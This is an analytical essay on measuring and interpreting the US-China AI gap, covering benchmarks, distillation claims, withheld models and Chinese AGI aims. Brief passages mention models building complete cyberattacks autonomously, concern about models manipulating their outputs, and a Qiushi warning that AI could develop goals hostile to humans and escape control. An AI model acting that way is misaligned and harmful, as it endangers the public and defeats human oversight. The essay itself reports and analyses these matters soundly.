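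A bigger problem is that the results go out of date within weeks. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot's newest model. One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored about 61% when CAISI tested it, slightly above the 57% CAISI had measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. The two tests may have been run under different conditions, but an official who relied on the July assessment in September would have badly underestimated Chinese models.

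GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model in NIST's list of publications in December 2026, although DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in September. CAISI may also know more than it publishes. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to the Commerce Department that some results were no longer being published. He was particularly concerned about models' ability to manipulate their outputs (Khanna 2026).

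### Eight months or 3 per cent

In 2026 Americans mostly measured the *capability gap*, the distance between the best American and Chinese models, in months. Epoch AI calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April that the gap was "several months or more" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). A report by the Center for a New American Security put it at three to 12 months. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 published a translation of the report in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) and warned readers in a preface that the report did not represent objective fact.

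In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. The state newspaper took the figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. Bloomberg Intelligence had reported 6 per cent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months.

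The same data can produce either a 3 per cent gap, which sounds like a tie, or an eight-month gap, which sounds long in AI. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using the scores CAISI published in May 2026.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
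| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (programming) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The average difference on the five mathematics and science tests is 3.4 points, so someone who looked only at those tests could fairly report that China was about 3 per cent behind. On the last three tests the average difference is 35 points.

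CAISI combines such results using *item response theory*, a statistical model from educational testing. It rates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between the two ratings determines the chance of success. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so by this measure GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

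If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a hard task, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. If V4 solves an easy task 97% of the time, its odds are about 32 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 450 to 1, or a 99.8% chance. The same difference in ability raises the chance of success by 43 percentage points on the hard task but by less than 3 on the easy one.

To measure the gap in months, an analyst looks for the date when American models first reached V4's level. CAISI dated this to the release of GPT-5, about eight months earlier. A weakness of this measure is that it can miss a sudden advance. If an American company released a model tomorrow that was far better than any before it, Chinese models would immediately be much further behind in ability, but the gap in months would grow by only a day, because it depends on when American models first reached the Chinese models'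 level.

An official who wants to know when China will have today's American capabilities should ask for the gap in months, and one who wants to know what each side can do now should ask for scores on hard tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages come from different data, and may understate the gap if they depend on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Both those percentages and the government tests show Chinese models catching up for much of 2026. The trend may not last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

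### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

In about a week in January 2025, Americans went from underestimating Chinese AI to overestimating it. Many people in the industry had thought China was years behind, and Zhang still describes the gap before DeepSeek as two to three years. Investors had assumed that only companies with huge numbers of advanced chips could build a leading model.

On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It scored about as well as o1, a similar model OpenAI had first shown the previous September. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which reduced the company's market value by almost $600 billion.

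Much of the alarm came from the training cost of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported in its technical paper on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying its reported chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The paper stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Yet many commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which serve customers and support years of research.

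A fairer comparison is with the cost of training a single similar American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly what the steady fall in training costs would predict. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and had a reason to play DeepSeek down, but Epoch AI and CAISI later found a similar lag.

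Some people then concluded that export controls had failed, or that advanced AI no longer needed much computing power. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits, because Sputnik was also a real achievement from which Americans inferred too much. American companies still acted as if computing power was valuable. By April 2026, according to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year.

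None of this required secret information. DeepSeek had published the V3 paper, including its caveat about the cost, a month before the shares fell.

### Did China copy its way to the frontier?

American companies have another explanation for China's progress, *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can send a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. According to Chan's testimony, Anthropic published a report in 2026 that attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. Chan spoke at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

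A week later the White House issued a memorandum on distillation. According to the passage quoted in the blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying American models through distillation, benchmark scores overstate what they can do by themselves. They could follow American models closely but would find it hard to overtake them, and they would fall behind if American companies blocked the copying. If their progress comes mostly from their own skill, blocking distillation would slow them only a little, and a Chinese lead would be a serious possibility.

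Chan told Congress that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. For instance, DeepSeek found a way to cut the computing and memory a model needs, and Z.ai adopted it. This is good evidence of independent skill, because a chatbot's answers don't reveal how to design a more efficient model, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's score comes from copying.

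The blog post offers a counterexample to the memorandum. GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model that critics suspected of being distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on the blogger's private hacking test, which a mere copy shouldn't do. But this was a single private test, and CAISI later found that even the newer GLM-5.2 solved fewer of CAISI's hacking challenges than Opus 4.6 did (39% against 46%).

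GLM-5.3 is harder to explain as a copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could, like Mythos Preview, build complete cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, one of the accusers. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, so Chinese developers should have had few of its outputs to train on, though they could still have distilled other American models.

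If the gap between American and Chinese models widens after American companies crack down on distillation, the copying explanation will look stronger. But the cause may still be unclear, because export controls, which Ahmed also lists as a pressure on Chinese developers, could widen the gap too.

American companies can use distillation to explain a shrinking lead without conceding that their Chinese competitors are good, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to deny distilling American models.

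### Unreleased models and restricted findings

Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so tests of public models show only the minimum a country can do. Mythos Preview gives some idea of the difference, because CAISI had access to it and could compare it with public models.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57% | 38% | 41% |
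| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 66% | 48% | 71% |
| PortBench (programming) | 80% | 61% | 78% |

An outsider who could test only the two public models would have put the best American ExploitBench score at 41% when it was 57%. On the other two tests, an estimate based on GPT-5.5 would have been nearly correct or slightly too high. The public models were also weaker for outsiders than in these tests, because CAISI tested all three models with some safeguards switched off.

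The United States has had a better view of Chinese models, but that view depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

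As long as Chinese companies published their best models as soon as they could, Americans had some reason to think that a model they hadn't seen did not exist. Even a two-week wait before release weakens that inference. If companies start to hold back their most dangerous models, Washington will learn much less from the absence of a release.

The same problem arises with discoveries made by AI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had restricted access to unpublished findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects stored data and communications. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Beijing therefore knows that the findings exist, but not which systems they affect or whether American intelligence agencies can use them.

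How much a Chinese official should infer from the restriction depends on whether the companies would also have restricted less serious findings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official initially sees a 20% chance that the findings would let the United States read Chinese government messages. If the companies restrict every finding, serious or minor, the estimate should stay at 20%. If they restrict all serious findings but only half of the minor ones, it should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The restriction may therefore have made Beijing more suspicious even if the companies acted purely to protect the public.

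The announcement itself points slightly the other way, because a government that planned to exploit a weakness would probably prefer that nobody mentioned it.

### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds leading models, so their governments look at the US-China gap from outside. Some mainly want to know how soon dangerous capabilities will reach criminals and hostile states. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between frontier and open-weight models as the time British organisations have to strengthen their defences. Once a capable open-weight model has been released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

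The institute used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. One of these, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and on the long attack it matched those released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to 10 months. It warned that the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out the following month.

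Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code, but it almost reached the wrong conclusion, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In early October the institute had found that advanced attack capabilities had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2. When it then ran GLM-5.3 through the 41 ExploitBench tasks, the new model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80.

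The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work to the scoring tool in 32 of the tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and ran it again. With the same weights, GLM-5.3 moved from last place to first, scoring 8.34 against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. The institute cautioned that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks it.

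Running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks would have cost about $680 at commercial prices. Almost any government, including Russia's, can afford that, and none needs China's permission. But a government that wants to test the strongest American models with their safeguards off has to ask the companies that own them.

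## American readings of China's aims

Testing a Chinese model shows what it can do, but not what China's leaders want it for. US intelligence has published only a few sentences on that question. Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues an Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified summary of what American agencies believe about their rivals. ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025) concluded that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for overtaking the United States in AI influence by 2030. In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) dropped "almost certainly" and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

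Beijing chose the same date itself in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is less clear what leading would involve. The 2025 assessment lists uses such as smart cities, mass surveillance, health care and intelligent weapons, while the 2026 one stresses adoption at home and abroad. In their passages on China's AI plans, neither mentions *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says that AI takes up far more of the 2026 assessment than of the two before it, so the agencies had room to mention AGI. Their classified reports may be more specific.

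### AGI or adoption?

Americans who follow Chinese AI disagree about whether China's leaders want to reach AGI before the United States or mainly want to spread useful AI through their economy. The answer affects the chances of mutual restraint. If China's leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, they could accept limits on the most powerful models without giving up much, as long as the limits left ordinary applications alone. They would have much more to gain from racing to build AGI first if they expected it to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

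Kyle Chan of Brookings, a prominent advocate of the adoption view, told Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He pointed to AI Plus, a national programme to build AI into manufacturing, health care, education, science and government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing to make models cheaper to run, attract more users, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that American companies are the ones pursuing AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption".

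Spending supports this view. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, but the money also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. Chan does compare China's effort to make advanced chips without foreign help to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. But this effort is weak evidence that China is pursuing AGI, because it would need the chips even if it just wanted cheap AI for its factories.

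The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, is the strongest statement of the opposing view. It argues that China's leaders see AGI research and AI adoption as parts of a single strategy, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. It lists institutions with AGI in their name or mandate. In 2020, for example, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched an AGI research programme.

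The argument is weaker on national policy, where it often depends on inferring AGI aims from documents that don't use the term. Jamestown describes AI Plus as setting "AGI-linked targets" because the policy promotes AI agents and large scientific models. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI Plus never refers to AGI or superintelligence. Both descriptions of the text are accurate, and the disagreement is about how much to infer from it.

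Both camps cite an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* highlights the official message that China should "maintain an application-oriented approach". Jamestown highlights Xi Jinping's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The leaders also heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world. They have therefore heard the case for AGI, but they may not have accepted it.

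Some Chinese AI executives say openly that they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive names it as the company's ultimate goal. Within weeks of the release of R1, Liang had met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is pursuing AGI. The Skeptic gave little weight to the meeting with Li, arguing that he meets many technology companies and that the government's annual work report, which he and Liang had reportedly discussed, promoted AI Plus rather than AGI. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that this could change.

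In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One passage encourages researchers to explore paths towards what many translators call AGI, but the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan concludes that AGI is important enough to include in the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan.

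By August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities. CNAS still did not think AGI was the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and thought it might never become one.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The five-year plan uses the term 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "in general use" or "general-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". In English, general-purpose AI is a system that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that writes code and translates letters, while AGI is a machine that can do most of what a human mind can. The Chinese term covers both, so a translator has to choose one, and an American who reads only the translation may not know that the term could also mean the other.

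The term 通用人工智能 appeared in the State Council's 2017 plan, which Jamestown treats as the beginning of an AGI policy. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes as the top leadership's first use of the term. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. The article described systems that could do several kinds of task, not ones that could outthink people. Party media often clarify the leadership's phrases in this way, so the article is good evidence that "general-purpose AI" was the right translation in 2023.

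In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that 通用人工智能 must mean AGI in the 2026 plan, though she agrees that one could safely read it as general-purpose AI in 2017. Her reason is that the drafters of the new plan had a separate term for general-purpose models. They told researchers to "explore pathways" towards 通用人工智能, and in the next sentence promoted 通用大模型, or "general-purpose large models", the technology behind chatbots.

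Other specialists are split on how to translate the phrase. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and thinks it describes how widely people can use a tool rather than how closely the tool resembles a human mind. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence.

Qian shows that the term means something other than today's large models, but it could still mean something short of a human mind, such as a system that combines language, vision and control of robots. Her reading fits the verb "explore" better, though, since chatbots that can do many kinds of task already exist and nobody needs to explore a path to them. Even if the term means AGI, the translation matters less because a government that tells researchers to "explore" AGI has not committed to building it by any date.

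Even when Chinese scientists clearly mean AGI, they may have a different idea of it than American developers do. Many Americans expect AI to reach human level by writing software and improving its own successors. Several leading Chinese scientists think it must also learn by acting in the physical world through robots, an approach they call *embodied AI*. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China treats this as a critical path to AGI. If that is right, factory robots, which look like evidence for the adoption view, could also be part of an attempt to build AGI. Qian thinks the officials who fund robots are probably concerned with China's shrinking workforce, while some of the scientists they fund have AGI in mind.

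In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the journal's term 智能爆发 can mean either an "intelligence explosion" or a looser "intelligence burst". The *Qiushi* article suggests that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously. This doesn't show that they want to build it first, since a belief that AI could escape human control is also a reason for caution. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may represent only the journal's view.

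English terms can be just as confusing. In 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI in general "super intelligence", a term that had usually meant AI far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### What would settle the question

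Chinese leaders can sincerely want both AI adoption and AGI, so more quotations from their plans and speeches probably won't settle which they put first. Their choices between the two would be more informative, especially when chips are scarce.

| What to watch | If leaders mainly want adoption | If leaders want AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Spread among many companies and regions | Concentrated in a few huge training clusters |
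| Foreign chips | Kept out when they hurt Chinese chip makers | Bought in bulk while they are available |
| Best models | Published to win users | Kept secret |
| Annual work report | Targets for use in industry | An AGI project with a budget and a person in charge |

The evidence on chips so far suggests that China is aiming for AI adoption rather than AGI. Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that China lacks huge clusters only because it lacks chips. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among many smaller sites. This could change, since the five-year plan mentions exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters.

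Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence of its aims. After the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and wanted to reach it before its rivals would probably have bought every chip it could, while one that expected AGI in 15 years might reasonably build up its own suppliers first. The import limits therefore suggest that Beijing is in no hurry to reach AGI, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't care about AGI.

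The evidence on whether China will keep its AI models open is mixed. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that China would promote its open-source models and help other countries develop AI. Chinese developers at the conference said they were under no government pressure to stop publishing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, noted that regulators were reportedly discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would not prove that Beijing was racing, since a government might also hold back a model because it was good at hacking.

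At the end of 2026, adoption looks like the leadership's main aim and AGI like a secondary but increasingly important one. The work report due in March 2027 will be a useful test of this reading.

### How outsiders misread China

Most Americans who argue about these documents read them in translation, so their interpretation can depend heavily on a translator's choices, such as whether to write "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese AI research in enough detail. CSET had an interest in saying this because it was looking for long-term sponsors for such monitoring, but the work is laborious and few organisations do it.

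Another common mistake is to treat one official's or company's views as China's. Liang wants to build AGI, but Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to concentrate on practical problems. People also choose their words to suit their audience. When Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a "general AI" competition, companies had a reason to describe ordinary products as general AI. Qian also found state-backed laboratories doing the opposite, presenting AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

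Analysts can also misjudge a rival by assuming it thinks as they do, just as the governments Jervis described assumed that others could see their arms were defensive. Transformer argues that American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. This can make China look more dangerous than it is, because someone who believes that AGI will decide the future will expect Beijing to believe it too.

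Qian describes Americans who heard little talk of AGI from Beijing and felt relieved, because it made China look less dangerous. But Chinese developers can do work that American developers call a step towards AGI without using the term. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Both were working on AI that helps to build better AI, and neither presented it as a route to AGI. A developer's statements about AGI are therefore a poor guide to how fast its models will improve.

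### Companies and the race story

American officials rely on AI companies for technical knowledge, and many of these companies benefit if officials believe that China is racing. According to Transformer, the *New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

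Transformer traces how companies have used the same story for different purposes since then. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put the United States behind China. Palantir and Scale AI used competition with China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, including to support looser copyright rules for training data.

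Transformer reports that by the end of the Biden administration, many policymakers thought AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. That belief helped shape the controls on chip exports. Some of Trump's advisers reject this view and define winning as having the world run on American technology. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips abroad, prefers their definition.

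Transformer acknowledges that some people who tell the race story sincerely believe it. Its account mostly shows who repeated the story and what they stood to gain. The evidence on whether the story is true comes largely from the same documents and specialists that the rest of the debate relies on. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy.

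### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, presents a detailed version of the case for staying ahead and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it does too little, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the second outcome would help the Communist Party automate repression and strengthen its army, and would push companies on both sides to release models with less testing.

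Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on Beijing wanting AGI. It describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and cites surveillance in Xinjiang, the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models, and tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips. Anthropic counts adoption as part of the competition, and warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them more widely. It also cautions against the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

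Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter, ChinAI, with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questions seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with its timetable. He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that in the paper Anthropic now expects it by 2028. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that armies could put new AI abilities to use "in weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, and found that countries took decades to reorganise around them.

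Ding doesn't think China would necessarily be better at adoption either. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at about half the rate of American ones. He objects to presenting the future as a choice between only two outcomes, and argues that tighter chip controls would make cooperation on safety harder. He concedes part of Anthropic's claim that the party would have had early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, though, because Chinese rules might require developers to report software flaws to the government.

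Past technologies are a weaker guide if AI improves very quickly. One of Ding's readers objected that, apart from one sentence, he dismissed the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Ding had addressed it with the example of a small OpenAI team that had AI write all its code but, for a time, still spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The example shows that reorganising work is slow, but some uses need little reorganisation. A few skilled hackers with a model like Mythos Preview could do a lot of damage long before most of the economy had adapted to it.

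If Ding is right that power comes from adoption, the adoption view is less reassuring than many American readers find it. Even if China ignored AGI, it could still become much stronger by using ordinary AI well, though more slowly.

Ding also questions whether Anthropic should be complaining about distillation when it had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated books. Anthropic does have an interest in the matter, because it competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models, and the measures it recommends would hurt them. But an interested party can still be right. The Army and Navy also had budgets at stake in the missile-gap estimates of 1960, and their forecast was the closest to the truth. If a company would say that China was racing whether or not it was, its claim alone is not evidence either way, and officials have to look at the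 evidence it offers.

Some of the evidence in Anthropic's paper is easy to check. Its figure for Huawei's computing output in 2026, 4% of Nvidia's, is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate. The paper's claims about motives are harder to test, and Anthropic is more skeptical of some interested parties than others. It treats Chinese executives' statements that they badly need American chips as confirmation that the controls work, but suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. The officials may well be doing so, but the executives also have an interest in influencing Washington, because they want access to the chips.

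## Chinese readings of America's aims

The White House made its aim to lead in AI explicit when it titled its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. Chinese analysts disagree about why Washington wants to lead, how far it would go to hold China back, and whether it has one policy or several.

It is hard to tell which of these views China's leaders share. The Chinese government publishes no close equivalent of the American Annual Threat Assessment, so outsiders have to rely on sources written for other purposes.

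| Source | What it can show | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | The line that officials have to follow | Vague, and often meant for foreigners too |
| Official documents | Priorities and programmes | Seldom analyse American motives |
| Military journals | What officers and defence engineers study | Writers may want funding, and secret assessments don't appear |
| University institutes | Full arguments, sometimes from people who advise officials | English versions may be a form of diplomacy |
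| State media | What the authorities want an audience to hear | May be a bargaining position |
| Private commentary | Views outside government | Authors may be selling something, and censors limit them |

An author's connections to officials make an essay more interesting, but they don't make it a statement of policy. An admission that goes against the author's interest is usually better evidence than a complaint. For example, a Chinese scholar who concedes that Chinese models still trail American ones probably believes it.

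### What military writers saw

A study from Lancaster University, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, gives the most systematic picture of Chinese military writing on AI. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title, and found 140 published between 1988 and 2022. They reviewed each one and used software to count words. Most of the articles' authors worked for Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

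Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and together the articles name it more often than all other countries combined. Chinese writers measured their own military's progress against America's and found it slow. They also used the United States as a model. When the White House published two reports on AI in 2016, many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and China issued its own national plan the next year. Some foreign analysts found the Chinese plan strikingly similar to the American documents.

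The United States was the main source of anxiety for Chinese writers. Chinese interest in military AI grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy. Many Chinese writers read the strategy as a plan to use AI to keep the US military advantage over China and Russia. Then AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University thought a country that started late on earlier military technologies could still recover, but that it might not be able to with AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote.

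Some of the people who expressed this anxiety may have benefited from it. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, which stood to gain from more military spending on AI much as the US Air Force stood to gain from a missile gap. People who write about military AI also tend to believe in its value. Two of them, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could leave the army less efficient and more confused, but the researchers found few others who shared their caution.

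The word counts measure how much attention Chinese writers paid to the United States, not what they thought its aims were, and the sample ends in 2022, before most of the events that now shape Chinese opinion. Still, the study is good evidence that Chinese strategists felt China was behind. They wrote mostly about narrowing the gap, while prominent Americans were warning that China had already won.

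### Staying ahead or holding China back

Most Chinese analysts who write about American AI policy think Washington is holding China back to preserve its own dominance. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, traces the growth of that effort in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

In Cai's account, the first Trump administration focused mainly on who might obtain American technology, and restricted particular companies such as Huawei. The Biden administration looked for what limited China's overall AI capability, and tried to control each step in producing it, from chip design to training. It called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Cai argues that the range of controlled technologies kept growing as officials added memory,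 manufacturing equipment and software.

According to Cai, the second Trump administration has shifted to competing over whole technology ecosystems, meaning the chips, models, software and standards that countries adopt together. It wants other countries to build on American technology, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to win customers abroad even if their models were as good as American ones.

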